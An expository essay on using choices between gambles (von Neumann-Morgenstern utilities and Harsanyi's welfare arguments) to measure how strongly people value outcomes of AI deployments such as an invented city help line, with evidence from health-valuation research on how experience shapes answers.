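# Measuring how strongly people value AI deployment outcomes by asking them to choose between gambles

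## How a choice between gambles can show strength of preference

In decision theory, a gamble is an option that yields one of several outcomes, each with a stated probability. Economists and philosophers use choices between gambles to measure strength of preference, which is how much more a person values one outcome than another. Suppose that a person will give up a tolerable outcome only for a gamble with a near-certain chance of a better one. She seems to have little to gain from the better outcome and a lot to lose if the gamble fails. Frank Ramsey proposed this way of measuring preferences in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its standard mathematical form in 1944. The economist John Harsanyi later argued that choices between gambles could also be a basis for judging what is good for a whole society.

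Strength of preference matters even in everyday decisions about deploying AI. Police in La Mesa, California, now use an AI voice assistant on their non-emergency telephone line to cut waiting times, according to ABC 10 News' *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls* (2026). In Riverside, California, the AI on the city's 311 line for municipal services is optional, and 93% of callers choose a human instead, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). A caller who slightly prefers a human voice would count the same in that percentage as one who has no other way of getting her problem solved. A council that wanted to remove the human option therefore could not learn from this figure how much its callers would lose.

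### What a ranking leaves out

Rankings also don't show how strong a preference is. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob submit identical ballots, ranking pizza above steak and steak above burgers. Alice mildly prefers pizza, while Bob is a vegetarian and pizza is the only option he can eat.

Researchers who study voting rules measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio between the social cost of the option a rule selects and that of the best option. Abbaszadeh and colleagues use a version in which voters and options are points in a space, and each voter's cost is her distance from the winner. No rule that uses only rankings, without chance, can guarantee a ratio below 3. If voters also mark every preference that is strong by a fixed standard, a rule can do better than 3 in many cases.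 These ratios are worst cases in a geometric model, and the loss in a real vote may be far smaller. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), theorists rarely dispute that people's preferences differ in intensity, yet the usual practice is to ask only for a ranking.

AI developers run into the problem when they train models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. The first model wins on two prompts through improvements in spelling and style worth 0.2 each. The second wins on one prompt by avoiding a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Counting wins favours the first model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training procedure that uses only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model, however many comparisons it has.

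One might hope to recover strength from frequency, on the theory that people choose an option more often when they prefer it more strongly. Whitfill and Slocum have a good reply to this. Nearly everyone will pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with it, and nearly everyone will pick accurate health information over dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same and the stakes are nothing alike. (Their own remedy is to ask people what an improvement would be worth to them in money. That is a riskless measure, meaning one that involves no gamble.)

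Ordinal utilities record only the order of a person's preferences, so any other numbers in the same order work equally well. Cardinal utilities also record the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The difference matters when a decision involves risk, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers to be dry with her hands free, then dry and carrying an umbrella, then wet. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 and taking it has 5, so she should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving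 the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she should leave it.

Most decisions to deploy an AI system are like the walker's, because nobody knows beforehand exactly how well the system will work. A city that knows only how its residents rank the possible results cannot tell whether the risk is worth taking from their point of view.

### An invented help line

Consider an invented city help line whose users have lived through three arrangements:

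- B: AI answers routine questions, and callers reach a human on request.
- M: human staff answer every call, and the waits are long.
- W: AI answers every call, and callers cannot reach a human at all.

Two of the users, Ana and Ben, rank these B, M, W, and a third, Cleo, ranks them M, B, W. An interviewer then gives each of them a standard gamble, which is a choice between a middle outcome for certain and a gamble between a better and a worse outcome. The interviewer varies the chance of the better outcome until the person finds the gamble and the certain outcome equally good. That chance is the person's indifference probability.

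| Respondent | Ranking | Certain outcome | Gamble that the respondent finds equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | B, M, W | M | 0.80 chance of B, otherwise W |
| Ben | B, M, W | M | 0.40 chance of B, otherwise W |
| Cleo | M, B, W | B | 0.10 chance of M, otherwise W |

In a vote, B beats M by two to one, and nothing on the ballots separates Ana from Ben.

### The axioms and the theorem

Turning these answers into utilities requires assumptions about how a person's preferences between gambles relate to one another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used four, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes them and the main doubts about them.

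- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good. This is easy to accept for two investment portfolios. It is harder to accept when the choice lies between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.
- Transitivity: if Ana finds B at least as good as M, and M at least as good as W, then she finds B at least as good as W. The usual defence is that a person whose preferences run in a circle will trade her way round it, pay for at least one of the swaps, and end up with what she had at the start and less money.
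- Continuity: if M lies between B and W, then some gamble between B and W is exactly as good as M. It follows that no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it rules a gamble out. Many people reject this when they imagine risking their lives for $10, although the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
- Independence: if Ana finds B at least as good as M, then she finds a 30% chance of B at least as good as a 30% chance of M, provided that the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. What two gambles have in common should make no difference to the choice between them, though in experiments it often does.

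Another technical assumption is that a gamble whose prizes are gambles is equivalent to a simple gamble with the same overall chances of each final prize.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, called its von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. She need not calculate anything, or even have heard of utility. Her preferences determine these utilities except for the zero and the unit of the scale, which anyone may set as they like.

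### From an indifference to a number

Since the zero and the unit are free, set u(W) = 0 and u(B) = 1 for Ana. The worst and best outcomes with these values are the anchor outcomes. A gamble that gives B with probability p and W otherwise has an expected utility of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If Ana finds M for certain exactly as good as this gamble, the two must have the same expected utility, and so

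u(M) = p.

Ana's answer therefore gives u(M) = 0.80, and Ben's gives u(M) = 0.40. For Ana, the step from W to M is 0.80 and the step from M to B is 0.20, so the first step is 4 times as large as the second. For Ben, the same steps are 0.40 and 0.60, so the first is two thirds as large as the second. Ana gets most of what she wants once human staff answer the phone, while Ben gains more from the shorter waits that come with B than from getting humans back.

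It may be easier to see why this works without any anchors. When Ana gives up M for the gamble, she takes a chance of 1 − p of dropping to W in return for a chance of p of rising to B. At the point of indifference the two sides balance:

(1 − p) × [u(M) − u(W)] = p × [u(B) − u(M)].

The step down to W is then p / (1 − p) times as large as the step up to B. If p is 0.80, Ana faces an 80% chance of the gain and a 20% chance of the loss, and these balance only if the loss is four times as large as the gain.

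Only ratios between differences in utility, like this one, are meaningful. Suppose an analyst sets W at 20 and B at 70 instead. Ana's M is then at 60, the steps are 40 and 10, and their ratio is still 4. In general, an analyst may replace u with a × u + b, for any positive a and any b. Subtracting one utility from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a. Ratios between the utilities themselves change with the scale. M's utility is 80% of B's on the original scale and 86% on the new one, so neither percentage tells us how good Ana thinks M is relative to B.

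Each person's scale also has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so Ana's 0.80 and Ben's 0.40 do not show that human staff matter more to Ana than to Ben. Ana might rarely call and care little which of the three arrangements is used, while Ben might depend on the line for his housing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who give the same answers about three holidays, although one sees them as ranging from a living hell to a dream come true and the other from bad to quite bad.

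Cleo's best outcome is M, so her anchors are different. With u(M) = 1 and u(W) = 0, her answer gives u(B) = 0.10. For her, moving from no human (W) to a human on request (B) is worth a ninth as much as moving from B to an all-human line (M). An analyst could also put Cleo on Ana's scale, with W at 0 and B at 1, which would put her M at 10. Her ratios would stay the same, but a sum of utilities over the three users would be very different, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either scale.

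The numbers become useful when the city faces an option that the interviewer never asked about. Suppose that the line now runs on human staff only, and that a contractor offers a new system. There is a 0.5 chance that it will work as promised (B), a 0.3 chance that the city will have to withdraw it and go back to human staff (M), and a 0.2 chance that budget cuts will leave callers with AI alone (W). Ana finds M exactly as good as a 0.80 chance of B, so by independence she can swap one for the other inside the offer. The whole offer then reduces to a single chance of B:

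0.5 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.74.

Ana should turn the offer down because she already has M, which is worth 0.80 to her. Ben should accept, because the offer is worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.62 to him, well above the 0.40 that M is worth. Cleo should refuse, because the offer is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35 to her and M is worth 1. So two of the three users would refuse the offer, although two of the three rank B above M. We could not have worked this out from their rankings alone. The theorem's proof relies on the same swap. It replaces every outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, so the preferred option is the one with the larger overall chance of the best outcome.

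### What the inference assumes

The theorem gives numbers that reproduce a person's choices between gambles, but treating those numbers as measures of strength of preference requires several further assumptions.

The respondent must understand the outcomes. Ana, Ben and Cleo have used all three arrangements, but someone who has never had a problem the AI could not solve may think of W as a small nuisance. Her indifference probability will then reflect her mistake about W as well as her preference.

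She must also take the probabilities at face value. If Ana hears "0.80" but treats it as 0.65, then M is worth 0.65 to her. The step from W to M is then less than twice the step from M to B, rather than the 4 times calculated from her raw answer.

Gambling itself must have no value, good or bad, for the person choosing. Ben might enjoy taking a chance. Ana might dread waiting for the result, or expect to blame herself if she gave up a tolerable service and ended up with W. Their answers would then reflect their feelings about the gamble as well as how much they value the three arrangements.

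Finally, the risk that a person accepts must reflect the strength of her preference. Critics have attacked this assumption most. Ana and Ben could feel the same about the gaps between B, M and W, but Ana could be more cautious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lara Buchak and others regard it as a defect that standard decision theories do not separate a person's aversion to risk from her attitude to quantities of the good at stake. As long as Ana's choices satisfy the axioms, they cannot show on their own how much of her 0.80 comes from caution and how much from satisfaction with the human staff.

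## Harsanyi's proposal and its conditions

The suspicion that an answer like Ana's 0.80 may reflect little more than caution is about as old as the method. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used vNM utilities to explain why people take risks, but remarked that this did not justify using them in welfare economics or ethics. Harsanyi published a short reply in 1953 and defended it for decades. His critics included Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, who held that vNM utilities merely express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

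Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, agreed that vNM utilities express attitudes to risk. He denied that they do nothing else. In his view they also explain those attitudes, by showing how much importance a person attaches to what she might gain and to what she might lose. (He needed the numbers for a utilitarian theory that judges policies by the average utility of the people in a society.)

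### Risk as evidence of importance

In Harsanyi's first example, Mr X pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The ticket pays back $1 on average, so it is a bad bargain in money terms. Harsanyi explains the purchase by how much the two sums matter to Mr X. Since he accepts these odds, the prize must be worth at least 1,000 times as much to him as the $5, although it is only 200 times as much money. Perhaps he needs the $1,000 for a deposit on a car he can't do without, while losing $5 would not threaten his food or rent.

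A lottery ticket is an awkward example because many people buy one for fun. Harsanyi's better example is a man who risked his life to get a university education by escaping from a despotic government that had tried to deny him one. Harsanyi calls this "a reasonably sure sign" that education matters very much to the man, and he sees nothing wrong with giving high social priority to helping him get it.

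Suppose the man had a 5% chance of being killed in his escape and would otherwise get his education. Going made sense for him only if 95% of the gain from an education was worth at least 5% of the loss of the life he already had, which means the gain was at least a nineteenth as large as the loss. This is only a lower limit, since he might also have gone at a risk of 10% or 30%. An interviewer can get an estimate instead by finding the risk at which he would be indifferent between going and staying. Both methods give only the ratio of the gain to the loss, so a man whose life at home was wretched, and who had less to lose, would have run the same risk for an education he wanted less.

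Harsanyi's wording allows for this. He says that a willingness to take sizeable risks is "one indication" of strong feeling, and that intensely felt desires deserve priority other things being equal. Refusing risks also doesn't imply weak feeling. Ana refuses most gambles on the help line, and on Harsanyi's account she does so because she has a lot to lose, not because her preferences are weak.

### Outcome utility and process utility

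Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, distinguished outcome utility, which is the value of what a person ends up with, from process utility, which is the pleasure or distress of gambling for it. He held that von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities concern only outcome utility. He argued that critics had misread the theory, because von Neumann and Morgenstern had made it clear that their utilities disregard the pleasure or displeasure of gambling.

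The economist Jacob Marschak's 1950 example of a mountaineer shows the difference. The climber prefers a route with a 95% chance of survival both to one with an 80% chance and to one that is perfectly safe. Marschak thought this irrational, but Le Menestrel (2001), in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, interprets it more charitably. If the climber cared only about outcomes, he would rank the routes by safety. He picks the 95% route because he also likes the thrill, which comes from the climbing and not from its outcome.

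Harsanyi returned to the distinction in a 1993 paper. According to Le Menestrel, he argued that expected utility theory covers only "outcome-oriented attitudes", and that process utility must be left out if the utilities are to be cardinal. Le Menestrel's own argument helps show why the feeling can't be kept by making it part of the outcome. Ana's certain option would become "M, without having gambled", but the theory builds its scale by placing outcomes inside gambles, and nobody can win that outcome in a gamble. Ana could then no longer swap M for a 0.80 chance of B inside the contractor's offer, which is how we worked out whether she should accept it.

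Suppose that Ana dreads any gamble over the help line, and that the dread is as bad for her as losing 0.10 on her scale. A 0.80 chance of B is then worth only 0.70 to her in total. Since she finds this gamble exactly as good as M, the outcome utility of M is 0.70. The step from W to M is therefore a little over twice the step from M to B, rather than the 4 times implied by her raw answer.

Harsanyi's distinction specifies which number we want but doesn't give us that number. If Ana answers 0.80, the interviewer can't tell whether a dread of gambling affected her answer. Harsanyi's theory excludes process utility by definition, but people's answers can still reflect it, so I think his reply to his critics, which defends the concept but not the measurement, is weaker than it looks. One precaution Le Menestrel mentions is to have people compare two gambles, so that neither option is certain.

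### Actual, informed and spurious preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi also argues that ethics and welfare economics should define a person's utility by her informed preferences. These are the preferences she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. They can differ from her actual preferences, which show in her choices and statements. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that doesn't work against his type of pneumonia because he believes it is the best one. Ron's actual preference is for that medicine, but his informed preference is for the effective one. Harsanyi calls an actual preference mistaken when it conflicts with the informed one.

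Harsanyi's 1977 paper has an earlier version of the same idea, in which he also requires careful reasoning and a state of mind that favours rational choice. These requirements go beyond vNM theory, which covers any preferences that satisfy the axioms, including Ron's.

Harsanyi admits that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. A further difficulty, which appears in one of his notes, is that an analyst has to judge what Ana would prefer using the best information the analyst has, which may contain errors. Two analysts with different information may therefore attribute different informed preferences to her. Ana can't tell them which is right, because she already uses the best information she has when she forms her actual preferences. When an interviewer asks what she would want if she knew all the facts, she can only repeat what she wants now.

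Harsanyi excludes spurious preferences, which can come from compulsion, as when a neurotic person washes his hands dozens of times a day, or from self-deception, as when people persuade themselves that they like whatever is fashionable or sophisticated. For example, a caller might praise an AI help line because she wants to seem modern. Harsanyi concedes that a genuine but unusual preference can be hard to tell from a psychological disturbance, and suggests that a disturbance is more plausible the more pointless the behaviour looks. This rule is risky for a survey because it would let analysts throw out any answer they don't understand.

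Harsanyi's example of a heavy smoker, Jack, shows why behaviour can mislead even when the facts are clear. Jack has concluded that he should quit and has gone to a doctor for help, but he lights up whenever he feels the urge. His desire to smoke is stronger in that he acts on it, and perhaps also in that it feels more intense. Harsanyi nevertheless says that Jack prefers to quit, because that is the desire he would choose to have satisfied. A person who spends hours a day with an AI companion and has sought help to stop may be in the same position, and if so, her usage log would be poor evidence of what she prefers.

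### Where experience comes in

People learn many of their preferences by repeating what satisfied them before. Harsanyi's example is a man who has drunk coffee every morning for years. The man has good reason to think that coffee satisfies him, but not that it is the best morning drink for him, because he has not compared it with many others or looked into their costs and health effects. Harsanyi doesn't think this matters much for drinks, where a better choice would add little to the man's utility and a settled habit saves him time, but he thinks important decisions deserve more effort.

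Like the coffee drinker, a caller who has only used the all-human line may know M thoroughly and still have a mistaken preference between M and B. A designer therefore has to ask about experience of the alternatives too.

Harsanyi doesn't strictly require first-hand experience either, because people can get the information they need in other ways. When he asks how we know that it is good to have friends, he answers that we know it from our own experience or from reports of other people's.

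Harsanyi gives two ways to find out another person's informed preferences, and reported experience also plays a part in these. An analyst can start from the person's actual preferences. If she doesn't know that one option has important advantages by her own standards and no significant drawbacks, she would very probably prefer it once she found out. Suppose a caller opposes B only because she believes the AI will never let her through to a human. She no longer has that reason once she learns that callers reach a human on request.

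The analyst can also look at the preferences of other knowledgeable people. If most of them value something highly because they have experienced it or learned about others' experiences of it, Harsanyi thinks it is reasonable to assume that a person with no interest in it would value it about as highly if she were better informed. He makes an exception for anyone with a special disability that would keep her from benefiting. On the help line, an example might be a caller whose stammer the AI cannot follow.

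Drawing on other people's preferences seems much less safe than starting from the person's own. Harsanyi says that people share most of their basic desires but differ widely in their priorities among them, even when fully informed. Cleo has used all three arrangements and still ranks M first. An analyst who adjusted her answer towards those of Ana and Ben would be replacing her preference with theirs, which would also violate Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. His example is Peter, a gifted young man who chooses history over mathematics. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job, but should not say that he chose wrongly because mathematics is the nobler subject.

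Sometimes the problem is how an outcome is described. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate, and asked what this man's informed preference was. Harsanyi answers that eating caviar with a trained palate and eating it with an untrained one are separate outcomes, and that the man would like the first and dislike the second. Using an AI help line may likewise be a different outcome for a caller who has learned how to phrase her requests than for a first-time caller.

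### Principles without a protocol

The nearest thing to a measuring procedure is in an encyclopedia entry, Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). It shows how a choice between two gambles, each with equal chances of two outcomes, reveals which of two differences in utility is larger. To apply it to the help line we need a fourth invented arrangement, R, in which callers hear only a recording. Ana is then offered two gambles:

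- an equal chance of W and M
- an equal chance of B and R

If she prefers the gamble between W and M, then

½u(W) + ½u(M) > ½u(B) + ½u(R).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(W) − u(R) > u(B) − u(M).

The step from a recording to an AI is therefore larger for her than the step from an all-human line to B. Both options are gambles, so this question also includes the precaution that Le Menestrel mentions. However, the question shows only which step is larger, while a standard gamble also shows how much larger it is.

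Harsanyi uses the comparison to prove that statements about differences in utility have behavioural meaning. The entry and the 1977 and 1992 papers offer principles but no steps for turning the comparison into a survey, such as how to choose outcomes, find respondents or word questions. None of them requires the outcomes in the gambles to be familiar.

The principles also assume that people's choices satisfy the axioms. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, calls the postulates of rationality inescapable for policy decisions, which is a claim about how people ought to decide. In the 1977 paper he concedes that people seldom behave consistently enough to come near full rationality, although he thinks they come near enough in most of economic life for the theory to explain a good deal.

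### A checklist for survey designers

These questions adapt Harsanyi's conditions to a survey. The practical checks are additions to what he wrote.

- **Are the respondent's answers consistent?** Ask her to rank the outcomes first, then see whether her choices between gambles fit the ranking and one another.
- **Is she judging the outcomes or the gambling?** Ask for her reasons. If she mentions suspense, excitement or blaming herself for a bad result, her number probably includes process utility.
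- **Does she have the relevant facts?** Test her on the ones that could change her answer, and record who decided which facts were relevant and on what evidence.
- **Does she know the alternatives?** Find out which outcomes she has lived through, which she knows from other people's reports and which she is only imagining.
- **Does each outcome include the state she will be in?** Say whether she will have had time to learn the system, and whether anything about her would stop her from benefiting.
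- **Is she calm and taking care?** A caller who has just spent an hour failing to reach a human should answer on another day.
- **Is the preference her own?** Look for signs of compulsion or of a wish to impress, but don't treat an unusual answer as a sign of either.
- **Does every correction rest on her own preferences?** Give her the missing fact and ask again where possible, and keep her original answer next to any that an analyst has inferred.
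- **Does the answer concern her own life?** Harsanyi kept malice, envy and other preferences about how other people fare out of social utility, so record these separately.

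## Choosing outcomes and people with experience of them

A survey designer first has to decide whose preferences to measure, which outcomes to compare and how well respondents must know those outcomes. Harsanyi gave little guidance on these choices. The best evidence on how experience affects people's answers comes from health research, so most of the numbers below concern illness and disability, not AI.

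### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder is anyone whose life would go differently under the outcomes being compared. On the invented help line that obviously includes the callers. It also includes people who need the line but have given up on it, relatives who call on someone's behalf, the staff who answer, and the taxpayers who fund it all. These groups don't face the same outcomes. For a member of staff, B might mean a day made up entirely of difficult calls, and W might mean losing her job. She needs her own descriptions and her own gambles. (How much weight each group should get is a separate question, which belongs with adding up preferences.)

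Health agencies have argued for decades over a similar choice. To compare treatments, they need utilities for living with various conditions, and they can ask either patients or the general public. Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, notes that the bodies that write guidelines in several countries prefer the public's values, although patients know the conditions better. The literature has not settled the question. The systematic review *Whom should we ask?* found 82 articles that discuss it, and sorted the arguments into 16 themes favouring patients' values and 19 favouring the public's.

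A city has the same problem with residents who have never called its help line. They pay for it and may need it, so they deserve a say, but they may know little about the outcomes they are asked to value. It seems best to survey them separately from the callers. If the two groups disagree, the city can then investigate whether the disagreement comes from their preferences or from how much they know about the service.

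### Which outcomes to compare

The outcomes should be ones that the decision could actually bring about, and the anchors should not be too far apart. Health researchers usually anchor their scales at perfect health and death. A designer who copied them might replace W with something dreadful, such as a caller losing her home because nobody dealt with her housing problem. Suppose that this outcome lies at −19 for both Ana and Ben, on the scales that put W at 0 and B at 1. Ana, for whom M is worth 0.80, is then indifferent when

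p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−19) = 0.80,

which gives p = 0.99. For Ben, whose M is worth 0.40, the same calculation gives 0.97. The two answers are now so close that an ordinary slip could reverse them. Extinction and utopia would stretch the scale much further still, and they bring other problems that need separate treatment.

Familiarity with the anchors matters at least as much as familiarity with the middle outcome, M. Every answer is relative to the anchors, so a respondent who misjudges the worst outcome, W, gives a misleading number for M even if she knows M perfectly. Unfortunately, the worst outcome is often the one the fewest people have experienced.

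### Writing the description

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate brief statements about the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Short statements are a sensible way to map broad attitudes across 71 topics, but this one would be too vague to use as an outcome in a gamble. One respondent might think of her own wages, another of the national average, and a third of cheaper medicine in poor countries.

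Vagueness does damage even when everyone's preferences are the same. Suppose that an interviewer describes W to Ana only as "AI takes over the help line". Ana assumes that a caller in real trouble would still get through to someone, and this milder outcome is worth 0.50 on her original scale. She is now indifferent when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.50 = 0.80,

so she answers 0.60. The analyst, who thinks that she has valued W, concludes that the step from W to M is 1.5 times the step from M to B, when it is really 4 times as large. Another caller with exactly Ana's preferences who took W literally would answer 0.80. The analyst would then report that two people disagree when they have merely read the sentence differently.

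Something like this may have happened in a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose direct cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. The organisation suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. If so, many respondents pictured a service that works when they answered the first question and their own government when they answered the second.

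The same survey also shows how bundling several features into one outcome makes choices hard to interpret. In it, 52% preferred a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, to a "Guaranteed Income Society", in which work is no longer central. Many of them said they chose jobs because work provides purpose and the company of others, but some of the appeal may lie in the shorter hours, which most people with jobs don't have now.

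A usable description of W might read as follows, with invented figures:

> For the next three years, an AI answers every call to the city help line. It picks up within a minute and solves about 80 of every 100 problems. Callers cannot reach a human by phone, however serious the problem. You have already had six months to get used to the system. The walk-in office, the website, your taxes and the number of city staff stay as they are today. After three years, the line goes back to today's arrangement.

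The descriptions of B and M should follow the same order and differ only in the features being compared, such as the waiting time and the chance of reaching a human. The sentence about city staff is artificial, because a city that automated its phone line would probably employ fewer people. It is included so that callers' concern for the staff doesn't affect their answers about their own service. The designer should ask the staff separately.

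Duration also matters because people experience a temporary condition differently from a permanent one while it lasts. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, which redirects waste through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. The change was permanent for 30 of them and might be reversed for the other 41. Over six months, life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the group whose operation might be reversed, although both groups had similar trouble with symptoms. The sample was small, and only 33 patients gave data at both the start and the end. Still, the result suggests that "for three years" and "for good" may describe different experiences from the first few months onwards.

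### What patients know and the public doesn't

In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed that it would be 0.39. Later studies found gaps of varying size and sometimes none. Peeters and A. M. Stiggelbout combined 30 of them, from which they drew 40 comparisons between patients and others (members of the public, professionals or people close to the patients). Patients gave higher values on average, by 0.20 standard deviations, which is a small difference. The gap varied with the method:

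| Method | Comparisons | Average gap on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off: how many years of life would you give up for full health? | 25 | 0.05 |
| Visual analogue scale: where on this line would you put the condition? | 22 | 0.04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01, not distinguishable from zero |

The last row may understate how much experience affects answers to gambles. Peeters's explanation is that people are so reluctant to accept any risk of death that their answers to the standard gamble cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for groups to differ. A survey about AI deployments with milder anchors would not have this ceiling, so it could well show a gap between groups.

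The gap also seemed to depend on what the patients were valuing. It was 0.67 standard deviations in the six comparisons where patients valued their own health, and 0.14 in the 34 where both groups valued a written description. We would expect this if much of the disagreement arose because patients were valuing their own health while the other group was valuing a description. But the contrast between the two sets of comparisons was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and Peeters does not draw conclusions from it.

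Peter Ubel and George Loewenstein think patients give higher values because healthy people underestimate how well patients adapt. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested this on 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, and each time they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The healthy group predicted that their average mood would be −0.38 if they were on dialysis.

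The patients were wrong too, predicting that their mood would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the healthy group's actual mood. So a patient who knows her own condition thoroughly can still take too large a risk to escape it, because she overestimates how much better she would feel if she were healthy.

Mood differs from strength of preference, however. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* explains that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished the utility shown in people's choices from the pleasure and pain they feel from moment to moment. A dialysis patient could be cheerful most of the day and still accept a real risk to get a working kidney, because she wants to travel or finish a career. Riis and colleagues themselves point out that people value meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood.

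Experience doesn't always make a condition look better, either. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with pain gave it lower utility than people without it. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate how bad invisible conditions are. Constant monitoring by software at work might be similar, since it leaves no visible mark and may be much worse to live with than to read about. People who oppose an AI system therefore may not change their minds after trying it.

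### Four grades of experience

The highest grade of experience is having lived with an outcome, but the timing of the interview also matters. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but they valued life with one much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. The researchers suspect that the former patients were relying on a theory of how the colostomy had affected them rather than on memories of living with it. Ana, Ben and Cleo have used all three arrangements but can be using only one now, and their memories of the other two may be just as unreliable. A designer can guard against this by interviewing people while they live with each arrangement,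 and by recording how long ago they last used the others.

The next option is a trial arranged for the study, in which the city switches randomly chosen callers to the AI-only line for a month. This would also provide respondents who had not volunteered for AI. But trials are short, and participants know they will end. The colostomy patients who expected a reversal did not become more satisfied over six months, so a month's trial may not show much about how people would feel once they had settled into a permanent arrangement. Early impressions can also mislead in the other direction. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) followed people with new amputations and colostomies. These patients expected to improve a good deal and later recalled doing so, but their reports at the time showed little change. The city also should not cut off callers with urgent problems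 from human help for a survey.

People who have neither lived with an outcome nor tried it can learn about it from others. In Peeters's interviews about rheumatoid arthritis, patients' partners gave values between those of the patients and those of the public, so close observation seems to affect how people value an outcome. Even a one-line report can have a large effect. *Sick but satisfied* describes an experiment in which people chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. Respondents were more likely to choose the longer life if the description added that the person in poor health was highly satisfied. They were more likely to choose the shorter one if it added that satisfaction with health was low, except where the condition already involved extreme pain.

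That influence is a reason for care, because if Ana relies on someone else's verdict, such as "I'm very happy with it," her answer partly measures that person's preferences. She can judge a fact, such as "I had to call three times before the AI understood me," by her own standards.

The lowest grade is a written description, and improving the description helps less than one might hope. Boyd and colleagues (1990) prepared and validated a description of life with a colostomy before asking five groups to value it. According to *Decision-making strategies*, patients with colostomies still gave the condition 0.92, against 0.80 from patients without them. Riis and colleagues' description of dialysis also seems to have been fair, because patients' predictions of the described person's mood closely matched their estimates of their own mood in a typical week. The healthy group read the same description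 and was wrong even about whether the mood was positive or negative.

Part of the problem is a focusing illusion, in which people think too much about what would change and too little about what would stay the same. In Peeters's interviews, members of the public who imagined having arthritis mostly named parts of life that the disease would damage, while patients named both good and bad parts. In some studies, exercises that prompt people to think about how they would adapt have raised the values the public assigns to health states. But Peeters reports that a follow-up using the time trade-off and the standard gamble found no effect, so a designer can't rely on such exercises to replace experience.

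### AI deployments that people have lived with

Several uses of AI are now common enough that a study designer can find respondents with long experience of them. These respondents usually know the everyday outcomes well but know little about the bad ones.

| Deployment | What regular users know | Who else lives with the results | What few users have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots at work | Faster drafts, and errors that they have to catch | Colleagues who check the work | Losing a job to the system |
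| Automated customer service | Quick answers, misunderstandings and transfers | Call-centre staff, and relatives who call for others | An urgent problem with no way to reach a human |
| Driverless taxis | Waits, routes and how the car drives | Pedestrians, cyclists and taxi drivers | A serious crash |

In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 98% of respondents encountered AI at least weekly and 72% said it had noticeably or profoundly improved their daily lives, yet 60% expected it to reduce the availability of good jobs over the next decade. These answers are compatible because respondents judged their own use of AI from direct experience, while their views on the job market drew on other people's experience. Six in ten knew someone who had lost a job to automation. A single question about whether respondents "have experience of AI" would not distinguish between these two kinds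 of experience.

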